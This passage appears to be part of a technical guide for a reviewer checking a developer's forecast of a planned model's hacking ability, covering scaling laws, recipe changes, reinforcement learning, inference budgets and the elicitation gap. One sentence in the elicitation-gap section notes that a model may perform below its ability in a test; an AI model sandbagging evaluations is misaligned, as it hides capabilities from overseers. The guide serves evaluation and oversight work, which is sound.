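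This method isn't yet reliable enough to be the only basis for approving a dangerous run. Delphi was the only true ladder in the study, and the researchers haven't tried the method on safety tests. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every task. For an agent, the researchers suggest that the hint could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish. The reviewer could test the method on the hypothetical developer's models by hiding the previous model's 20% score and predicting it from trial models given hints. If that prediction fails, the reviewer has no reason to trust the method on a task that no model can do.

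The probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution can also help forecast its score before it can solve any problems. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the relationship between this probability and the final score stayed stable as compute varied by a factor of about 100,000, a much wider range than for their other formulas. But the forecasts were no more accurate overall, and a model may solve a problem differently from the worked solution, which is likely in hacking. This evidence can therefore support a forecast made another way, but shouldn't replace it.

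A third substitute is to divide the task into milestones and test each separately, starting the model from a prepared position. Smaller models may succeed at some milestones even if none completes the task, and the developer can extrapolate those scores. But multiplying the scores together can underestimate the model's chance of completing the whole task. If a model has a 10% chance at each of two milestones and the chances are independent, it will complete both about 1% of the time. If both milestones depend on the same piece of knowledge, it may complete both 10% of the time.

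Even when every attempt fails, the conclusion depends on what happens after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four milestones, where the model makes ten attempts at each from a prepared position and fails them all. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, these results can support, at 97.5% confidence, a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts, with each try at a milestone counted as one attempt. If the model keeps its progress, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. A hacker who keeps access to one computer after failing to reach the next is closer to the case where progress is kept. The calculation also assumes that the model does no better in real use than from the prepared positions, and the tests don't check this. The result covers only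 the model tested, so it can't certify the larger one that the developer wants to train.

If none of these substitutes passes a backtest, the reviewer should record that the filing contains no usable forecast for that ability, rather than writing "0%", which would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

### From the test to the dangerous ability

Even if a developer correctly forecasts that a model will score 40%, someone still has to work out what harm a model with that score could do to a real company network.

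The most direct evidence comes from experiments that measure uplift, meaning how much a model helps people with a harmful task. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large studies of this kind can take months. It proposes using results from older models to fit a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, and repeating the human experiments as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passes a set level. This is still a proposal, and for an unfinished model the benchmark scores would themselves be forecasts. The formula would also have to extrapolate beyond every model tested in the experiments.

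Structured judgement is quicker. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method in which an expert assumes that a particular benchmark task is the hardest a model can solve consistently. The expert then estimates how often a given kind of attacker with access to that model would succeed at one step of an attack on a given target, starting from the attacker's success rate without the model. The expert also gives a plausible minimum and maximum. The result is still an opinion, but the reviewer can see which step the experts disagree about.

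Extrapolating from ordinary cases to rare harmful ones can also badly underestimate the risk. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes forecasts of rare harmful outputs based on samples of 44 prompts. For all eleven models tested, the forecasts were too low for at least some larger numbers of prompts, in one case by a factor of 246. These forecasts were for heavier use of the same model, not for a larger model, so the factor of 246 can't be applied to the hypothetical filing. But they show why a low average on a small test is weak evidence about the worst cases.

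The reviewer should ask the experts about several scores, not only the 60% threshold. If the experts conclude that a model scoring 50% could already break into a well-defended network, the threshold must drop to 50%. The forecast would still be 40%, but the headroom would fall from 6.7 to 2.6.

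## Allowing for changes in architecture, data and algorithms

The forecast of 40% treats the planned model as a larger copy of the previous one. Developers rarely build one, because between two big runs their researchers find better designs, cleaner text or faster ways to train. Suppose the developer's assumption register lists four changes: a new way of relating tokens to each other, a new optimiser (the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the parameters), a stricter filter for the training text and a different learning-rate schedule. The developer writes that their combined effect is too small to change the forecast. The reviewer has to find out whether that is true at 10²⁷ FLOP.

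### What a new recipe does to the curve

Since a scaling law holds for only one recipe, a new recipe has a curve of its own. If model size and text grow in step, the reducible loss under either recipe falls roughly as

reducible loss = k / C^γ

where C is the training compute and the developer fits k and γ. With logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line, and γ is its steepness. A new recipe may lower k and leave γ alone. The line then shifts, and the new recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every size. If the recipe changes γ, the two lines have different slopes, and the saving depends on how large the model is.

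The usual measure of the saving is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old recipe would need to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new recipe used. Multiplying a run's compute by this gain gives its effective compute, which is the compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, so it can differ between a small trial and a full run.

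Suppose the developer has trained one model with each recipe at 10²² FLOP, and the losses on the same held-out text are 2.144 for the old recipe and 2.139 for the new one. The old recipe's curve has a floor of 1.817, so the reducible losses are 0.327 and 0.322. Near this point γ is about 0.178, so the old recipe would need (0.327/0.322)^(1/0.178) ≈ 1.09 times as much compute to match the new model. If this gain is the same at full scale, the planned run has an effective compute of 1.09 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The forecast score then rises by less than a point, which the developer can give as a reason to ignore the changes.

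The case fails if the slopes differ even slightly. Raising γ from 0.18 to 0.19 makes the gain grow by about 14% with every tenfold increase in compute. Over the five tenfold increases from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP, the gain would nearly double.

### How fast methods improve

Training methods become two to three times as efficient each year, according to most published estimates. For the best-known estimate, published in 2024, Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that efficiency rose an estimated 22,000-fold, or 2.83 times a year. Large models also tended to use newer methods, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of method. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that correcting for this may cut the estimate about tenfold.

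Gundlach's team tried to estimate the total gain by adding up the effects of individual methods, which they measured in experiments. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain when they extrapolated to the compute of 2023, or 2.1 times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Better algorithms cut that time 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. But this measure misses methods that help only models much larger than GPT-2.

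Leading companies may be improving their methods faster. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of efficiency inside the companies among the biggest unknowns in their field. Even over the 145 days of the planned run, efficiency would increase by a third if it grew 2.1-fold a year, but would multiply by 2.5 if it grew tenfold a year.

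A yearly rate also depends on what it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger models that use only some of their parameters on each token, as the largest K2-Horizon model does. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to the kind of network common before 2017, but stays at about double that of otherwise similar models that use every parameter. So a reviewer learns very little from a developer's claim that "our methods improve by 60% a year" unless the developer names the old recipe, and would do better to measure the four changes directly.

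### Gains that grow with scale

The pre-2017 network in that example is the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of most language models, relates the tokens of a passage to each other directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes, tuning the learning rate for each. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending both trends to the compute used by leading models in 2017 gives about a 77-fold gain.

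They then replaced four components of a modern Transformer, including its learning-rate schedule, with older versions. The lines for the two versions were almost parallel, so the improvements since 2017 had shifted the line without making it noticeably steeper. Changing the optimiser also had about the same effect at every size. Most of the individual changes they tested gave less than a twofold gain.

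Gundlach's team estimates that two changes account for 88% of the progress it could explain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and the move from Kaplan's balance of model size and text to Hoffmann's. Both bring larger gains at larger scales. The exact share is doubtful, since the team's largest model had only 29 million parameters and LSTMs might have scaled better with more tuning. Still, the experiments give a reviewer some idea of which changes to examine. Of the hypothetical developer's four changes, the new optimiser and schedule will probably only shift the curve. The new way of relating tokens deserves more suspicion, because the switch to Transformers was a change of that kind. The text filter is harder to judge, because the team ran no experiments on data.

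Davidson illustrates the danger with invented numbers. A new design gives a gain of 1.1 in runs of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 in runs of 10²⁵. A developer that tried it only at 10²⁰ would reasonably call it a minor improvement. If the gain grew steadily in between, trials at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP would show gains of 1.1, 1.4 and 1.8, a clear upward trend. If that trend continued to 10²⁷ FLOP, the gain would reach 6.7 and use up all the headroom in the hypothetical filing.

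Companies may already have the figures to check this. Davidson guesses that they use last year's scaling curve to calculate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match a new model's performance. In his example, a new model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP matches what the old methods would do with 10²⁶, a gain of just over 3 times. He suggests also training a model with the new methods and last year's compute, 10²⁵ FLOP. If that smaller model matches an old one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at the old scale is 2.5 times, and the rest came from scaling up. Davidson wants the smaller figure because he is asking how fast AI could improve if compute stopped growing, but a reviewer assessing a run ten times larger than the last one needs the larger figure.

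### The paired-ladder test

To measure how a gain changes with size, the reviewer asks for paired ladders, one trained with the old recipe and one with the new, at three or more sizes. Two sizes would give a slope but would not show whether the trend is steady. Suppose the hypothetical developer already has one pair and adds two more, at 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Compute per model | Loss, old recipe | Loss, new recipe | Compute-equivalent gain |
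|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 2.144 | 2.139 | 1.09 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 2.034 | 2.029 | 1.14 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.961 | 1.956 | 1.22 |

The new recipe lowers the loss by 0.005 every time. Because the curve flattens as models grow, the old recipe needs more and more extra compute to achieve the same reduction. If the changes had only shifted the curve, the difference in loss would have shrunk to about 0.002 by 10²⁴ FLOP. A difference that doesn't shrink is therefore a warning that the changes did more than shift the curve.

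The reviewer then extends the trend to 10²⁷ FLOP. The gain there will be about 1.4 if it keeps growing by the same percentage at each step, or about 2 if the difference in loss stays at 0.005. Another pair at 10²⁵ FLOP would hardly help to decide between these figures, because the two predictions for the new model's loss would differ by less than 0.001. The reviewer uses the higher figure.

Random variation between training runs can change the estimate substantially. The second method would give a full-scale gain of 1.75 if the true difference were 0.004, and about 2.4 if it were 0.006. So the developer should train several copies of each model from different random starts. It also has to tune both recipes equally well at every size. Gundlach and colleagues warn that better settings can greatly reduce one method's apparent advantage over another, so a company that wanted its changes to look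 harmless could tune the old recipe carefully and the new one badly.

To find out which change is responsible, the developer takes the full new recipe, removes one change and retrains at all three sizes, then repeats this for each of the other changes. If the gain stops growing only when the new way of relating tokens is missing, that is the change to study further. The developer shouldn't multiply these results to estimate the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual improvements, they got 21.7, but a model with all of them had a gain of only 7.9. The total can also be larger than the product if two changes work only in combination.

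A text filter that keeps more computer code might barely change the loss on general text but still make the model much better at hacking. To check the filter, the reviewer should therefore repeat the comparison using scores on the dangerous-capability test wherever the small models score clearly above zero.

Where they don't, worked solutions may help. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well models predicted each token of expert solutions, weighting some tokens more than others. They used this measure to rank 18 models from six families on difficult reasoning tests. On a scale where 1 means the correct order and 0 means no relation to it, the best version of the measure scored 0.81, while loss on ordinary web text scored 0.36. In another experiment, models with 4 million to 90 million parameters were enough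 to rank 25 collections of training text reliably for a model with a billion parameters. A reviewer can use a ranking to detect that the new filter favours hacking, but not to estimate how much extra compute would produce the same improvement.

Finally, the developer keeps a dated list of every change it makes after filing, including any that seemed useless in trials. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. Just before the run starts, the reviewer compares the training software and settings with those used for the new ladder. If any difference is missing from the list, the reviewer has reason to pause and ask the developer about it.

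These tests take little compute. Training three copies of every model in both ladders would use 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and removing each of the four changes in turn, with one copy per size, would use another 4.4 × 10²⁴. The total is about 1.1% of the planned run, or a day and a half of the full cluster's time. Tuning would add to this, but the developer may already have many of the old-recipe models from its original ladder. The developer may be more concerned about the delay than the compute.

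### What paired ladders can miss

A method that improves models greatly, but only above 10²⁵ FLOP, would not show up in ladders that stop at 10²⁴. Gundlach and colleagues argue more generally that developers may need large amounts of compute to discover such methods. Neither the reviewer nor the developer would predict this kind of improvement, and the first sign of it would be an unexpectedly low loss during the main run.

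Changes in data can also make the test unreliable, because small models train on only a small part of the new text. They can't show what happens when the developer runs out of the best material and has to add worse material or repeat the same pages. If the new recipe also splits text into different tokens, losses per token aren't comparable, so the developer has to convert them to loss per character first.

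The ladders also measure only the recipe that the developer hands over. If the developer has a better recipe ready and plans to switch to it after approval, the test results will be accurate for the submitted recipe but won't cover the one the developer will use.

### Improvements between filing and completion

The temptation to switch is greater if methods are improving quickly, and AI itself now seems to be speeding up that improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was probably improving its models' performance on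 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The main public evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Using that guess, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

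Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's may have done the same a year later. Industry-wide data fit the first half of this explanation, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. If nostalgebraist is right, the speed-up came from one new method and won't necessarily keep growing. That should reassure a reviewer only slightly, because under either explanation a forecast based on the older trend would have been too low.

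METR's factor of two can't be applied directly to a training run, because it measures progress in test scores from all causes, including extra compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace on their own. Methods have historically improved by a factor of 2.1 a year, so they would then improve by a factor of about 6 to 9 a year. At this very rough rate, they would improve by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 during the 145 days of the planned run.

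A developer can't apply most of those improvements to a run in progress. It can change the text, the learning rate and the mid-training stage, but changing the model's basic design means starting again. The period between filing and the start of training is riskier, because the developer can still change everything. The reviewer therefore makes approval depend on a frozen recipe. To adopt a better one, the developer has to train a new ladder and file again.

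Because the recipe is frozen, the allowance has to cover only the four listed changes. The reviewer sets it at a factor of 2, the higher result from the paired ladders. If the lower loss improves the test score in the usual way, the developer's curve then gives a score of 47% instead of 40%, which is one point below the top of the developer's 90% interval.

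## Allowing for later training, inference compute and tools

Even if the developer follows its filed training recipe exactly and pre-training ends at the predicted loss of 1.859, the finished system could score well above the forecast 40%. In making that forecast, the developer assumed that everything after pre-training would work as it did for the previous model. But the developer may run more reinforcement learning, let the model reason for longer over each task, or give it better tools. Any of these can raise the score without changing the pre-training loss.

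### Reinforcement learning

The gains from reinforcement learning follow a different curve from those of pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour) to study that curve. They fitted this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A is the ceiling R would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

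The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training on a model with 8 billion parameters and extended it to 100,000. The actual scores stayed close to the prediction. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours was accurate up to 45,000. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 2 points in the curve's ceiling.

So the team could predict the final result between a third and a half of the way through a run. By then, according to the fitted curves, the smaller model had already made about 93% of its possible gain (at 50,000 GPU-hours) and the larger one about 90% (at 16,000), so the team was predicting how the curve would flatten. This is still useful, because the kind of power law used for pre-training, fitted to the same part of the smaller model's run, gave a ceiling of 100% when the actual ceiling was about 65%.

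A reviewer deciding whether to approve the run has no such data, because reinforcement learning on the planned model hasn't begun. Curves from earlier models help only if the recipe stays the same. In one of the team's early recipes, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. That 9-point gain is more than the 8 points the hypothetical developer allows above its forecast, and a developer could easily leave such a change off a list of new methods. In the team's final recipe, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Short trials can also favour the wrong recipe. For example, allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling.

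Khatri and colleagues predicted scores on mathematics problems like those in the training data. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks and extended two runs to nearly twice the compute used to fit the curves. Their predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. Over the fitted range, an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute were often almost identical. They separated beyond that range, where one run stayed closer to the line and the other levelled off. A reviewer who sees only a short run should therefore use the straight line, which gives the higher prediction.

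The same study found that after two models were trained on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, one improved on many other tasks while the other got worse on them. A smooth curve for programming is therefore weak evidence about hacking unless the developer has measured hacking too. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in general, argues that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary training environments.

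There is better news about the link with pre-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The lower a model's pre-training loss, the higher its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was 0.93 to 0.99 in size and grew with the amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. The researchers combined the two effects:

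score = f(loss) + g(parameters, tokens) × log₁₀(C/C₀)

C is the reinforcement-learning compute and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The researchers fitted f and g to their runs. They found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

If this holds for large models, a reviewer could use the loss forecast to predict the finished model's performance. But the chess runs used at most about 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning, and the planned model would use 7 × 10²⁵, about 700,000 times as much. Most of the runs also ended too early to reveal a ceiling. The hypothetical developer should therefore repeat the test on its own ladder, giving several trial models the planned kind of reinforcement learning and checking whether their losses predict their final scores.

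### How long the model may think

Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to make use of longer reasoning. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, the philosopher Toby Ord separates this effect from the improvement in answers of the same length. On a set of hard mathematics questions, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points when answers stayed the same length, and reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28. A tester who allowed only short answers would have seen less than a fifth of the improvement.

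Inference compute is the computing that a finished model uses to produce an answer, and testers usually limit it by capping the number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raised those caps. The table gives the average gain across six models.

| Test | Usual cap, in tokens | Raised cap | Gain in points |
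|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests gained little partly because their usual token caps were already high and the researchers less than doubled them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those tests by about 25%. By contrast, raising the cap more than 600-fold hardly helped on HealthBench. A reviewer therefore has to measure the gain from extra tokens on each test rather than assume a standard one.

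More inference compute greatly improves models' performance on hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 short hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI also estimated the longest hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. In an earlier AISI study of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill.

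A low cap also cuts off the longest tasks first, and in hacking those may well include the most harmful ones. AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, with an hour of human work taking millions of tokens and a week's work taking billions.

For these reasons, the hypothetical developer has to include a token budget in its forecast, such as "40% with 2.5 million tokens per task", and give separate forecasts for larger budgets.

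Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that 100 times more inference compute gives the same gain as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The estimate relies heavily on a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model. As Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

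Epoch AI accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer reasoning but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's chart has few points and omits the compute values, and better methods can change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe, for example, improved more than twice as fast as an older one. The 10,000 figure is too uncertain to use in a safety calculation, but both sides agree that the gains come largely with longer reasoning, which is reason enough to require a stated budget.

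Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. An attack that needs $50,000 of computing when a model comes out might need only $5,000 a year later. A budget that seems unrealistic to a reviewer at the time of filing may therefore become ordinary while people are still using the model.

Another reply to Ord suggests how to set the budget. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from taking on larger tasks, which also need more work from people. It recommends comparing the model's cost with what a person would cost for the same task. Its graphs illustrate the distinction with invented data, not measurements. A developer could still use the idea by letting the model spend up to the human cost of each task, instead of applying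 the same cap to a ten-minute task and a ten-day one.

### Tools and the elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows a model can do and what the model can do with the best prompting, tools and further training. The gap exists because testers have limited time and skill, and because others may later find better ways to use the model. A model may also perform below its ability in a test.

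The best-known early estimates come from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, having it reason step by step, and building agent software, which lets copies of a model divide up a task and check their own work. For each technique, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, measured here on test scores instead of loss. The gain was above 5 for most techniques and above 20 for some. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model taught to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute.

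These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues worked from other teams' published results, often on tests chosen to favor the technique. A calculator that greatly improves a model's arithmetic score, for example, may not improve its other skills. Many of the techniques are also standard now. A developer that forecasts a finished model's score in 2026 has already included step-by-step reasoning and basic tools, so the remaining gap should be smaller than in 2023.

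The gain is still substantial in newer measurements. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. From the first submission to the best result, scores rose by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they didn't. Hackers often get this kind of feedback, because they can see whether a break-in has worked.

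The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple and treat the results as a lower bound. They also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, partly by solving harder tasks. A gap measured on the previous model could therefore understate the gap for the planned one.

### Do rules based on pre-training still work?

Laws that select models by their training compute may work less well if much of a model's ability comes after pre-training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that such laws are becoming less effective. While larger pre-training runs drove progress, regulators could track the chips and roughly predict the results. But companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large runs, and good training text was running short. If progress now comes from reasoning or better methods, a compute threshold may miss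 the models that matter, and more companies may be able to build them. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* also reports signs that the old assumptions are becoming unreliable.

The hypothetical developer would soon face the shortage of text. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of usable text. The planned run would use 83 trillion, and another tenfold increase in compute, split equally between model size and text, would need about 260 trillion.

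Caputo's argument about reinforcement learning, though, looks weaker than it did in early 2025. He thought regulators might have to interpret the AI Act's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" very broadly to cover reasoning models, but the European Commission's later guidelines count reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that pre-training still strongly influences how good the finished model will be. Caputo himself expects regulators to cope if a new kind of scaling keeps large companies in the lead and their progress predictable. Khatri and colleagues' curves are some evidence that progress will be predictable.

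His argument is stronger for inference compute and tools. AISI's hacking estimate rose from 2 hours to 14 with no additional training, so no threshold based on training compute could have detected the increase. Such a threshold still works as a filter, but the reviewer needs other evidence to judge whether a forecast covers the finished system.

### What the developer has to state

The developer knows most of its plans for later training when it files. Besides the prompts, tools and number of attempts, which any testable forecast has to specify, it should state:

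- each planned stage after pre-training, with its compute, the kinds of task it uses, the longest answer it allows and any tasks that resemble the dangerous ability;
- the reinforcement-learning curves of earlier models, including runs that became unstable (Khatri and colleagues found that training usually broke down when the length limit cut off 10% to 15% of answers);
- the token budget for each task, with further forecasts for 10 and 100 times that budget;
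- the agent software the model will have during the test and the feedback it will get after each submission;
- the staff time and computing that went into getting the best results from the previous model;
- who will be able to train the model further after its release, and how long the forecast should remain valid.

Some training stages, like the K2 Team's last one, depend on weaknesses found late in training. For such a stage, the developer can set an upper limit on the compute, name the kinds of task it may add, and agree to file again if it goes beyond them.

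The last item matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights. Davidson and colleagues found that some improvements needed less than 0.01% of the original training compute. For the planned model, 0.01% is 10²³ FLOP. About 530 A100 chips running at their rated speed could perform that in a week. Many organisations could afford that much compute, and the developer would have no control over what they trained the model to do.

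### The allowance for later improvements

Suppose the hypothetical forecast of 40% assumes 2.5 million tokens per task, one submission and the agent software that the developer used for its previous model. The reviewer asks the developer to spend a month getting the best possible score from that model. With 25 million tokens per task, several submissions, newer software and a short course of extra training, the model solves 285 of the 1,000 tasks instead of 200. On the developer's curve, tripling the training compute would give the same rise, from 20% to 28.5%. The reviewer therefore sets the allowance at a factor of 3.

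This factor alone raises the forecast for the planned model from 40% to 52%, above the developer's 90% interval. The 12-point gain is close to the average gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. This comparison is only a rough check, because those tests measure other skills and the gains varied widely between models.

A factor of 3 is not especially cautious. Davidson and colleagues' survey would support a factor of 5 or more, and the planned model may gain more from a large budget than the previous one did. A factor of 3 is reasonable only because the forecast already includes reinforcement learning and ordinary tools. If the developer had forecast the score of a pre-trained model with a plain prompt, the reviewer would need a much larger allowance.

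The reviewer should also apply the factor in one direction only, moving the whole forecast upwards instead of widening the interval on both sides. A forecast of the loss can be too high or too low, but a test can't overstate what the model and its tools can do, except through lucky guesses or leaked answers. Cheng and colleagues found that further training sometimes makes a model worse at other tasks, but the developer still has the earlier checkpoint, and nobody has to use a tool that doesn't help.

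## Comparing the forecast with earlier models

All the checks so far rely on the developer's own models and records, so one hidden flaw in that material could distort every result. The reviewer can guard against this by making a second forecast from models that others have built and tested. This requires only published benchmark scores, the planned run's compute or completion date, and the means to run the filing's hacking test on public models.

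### From many benchmarks to a few factors

Other developers' models come in families, each built in one way at several sizes. Ten times the compute improves some families much more than others, so the models don't form a single series ordered by compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to combine the families despite this difference.

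The researchers began with a table of scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the eight sets of scores contain much of the same information.

They then simplified the table with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that explains most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first combination, or factor, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The first factor is roughly an average of all eight scores, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

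Next, they related each factor to compute, one family at a time:

factor = θ × log₁₀(C) + ν

C is the training compute, and each family has its own θ and ν. θ for the first factor was 0.52 in the Llama 2 family and 0.13 in the OPT family, so a tenfold increase in compute brought four times as much improvement in Llama 2 as in OPT. The lines fitted closely, but open families typically have only three to five models, and a straight line often fits that few points well.

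Finally, they predicted the score on a new test from the factors:

score = σ(β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + β₃F₃ + α)

F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the factors, and σ is the logistic function. The other numbers are the same for every family, so results from one developer's weak models can help predict the score of another developer's strong one. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. They also reproduced their main findings with 10 to 20 well-chosen models, few enough for a regulator to test.

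For the hypothetical filing, the reviewer would run the hacking test on about 20 public models to fit the last formula, and use the developer's earlier public models to find θ and ν. This assumes the planned model belongs to the same family as the earlier models. If the developer has improved its recipe, the family's old line will probably underestimate the planned model's score.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

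*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best score that developers can expect after post-training, given the compute used in pre-training. It uses results from about 7,000 models on six benchmarks.

The researchers estimated the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed, because a curve through the very highest scores would depend too much on a few outliers. They used quantile regression, in which a model above the curve adds 49 times as much to the fitting error as a model the same distance below it. This pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models lie above it. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated 98th percentile is 54% on MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, and 83% on IFEval, a test of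 following instructions.

To see whether the boundary holds over time, Zhang's team divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and tested each curve on the next period's models. On four benchmarks, which cover knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The boundary moved on MATH Lvl 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. The researchers then tested another 2,400 models, some released as late as March 2026. The old boundaries mostly held. The main exceptions were again on MATH Lvl 5, where the boundary had risen mainly for models with the most compute.

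Hacking probably resembles mathematics in this respect, because a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer and so reinforcement learning works well. The reviewer should therefore expect the boundary for hacking to rise, and refit it whenever strong new models appear.

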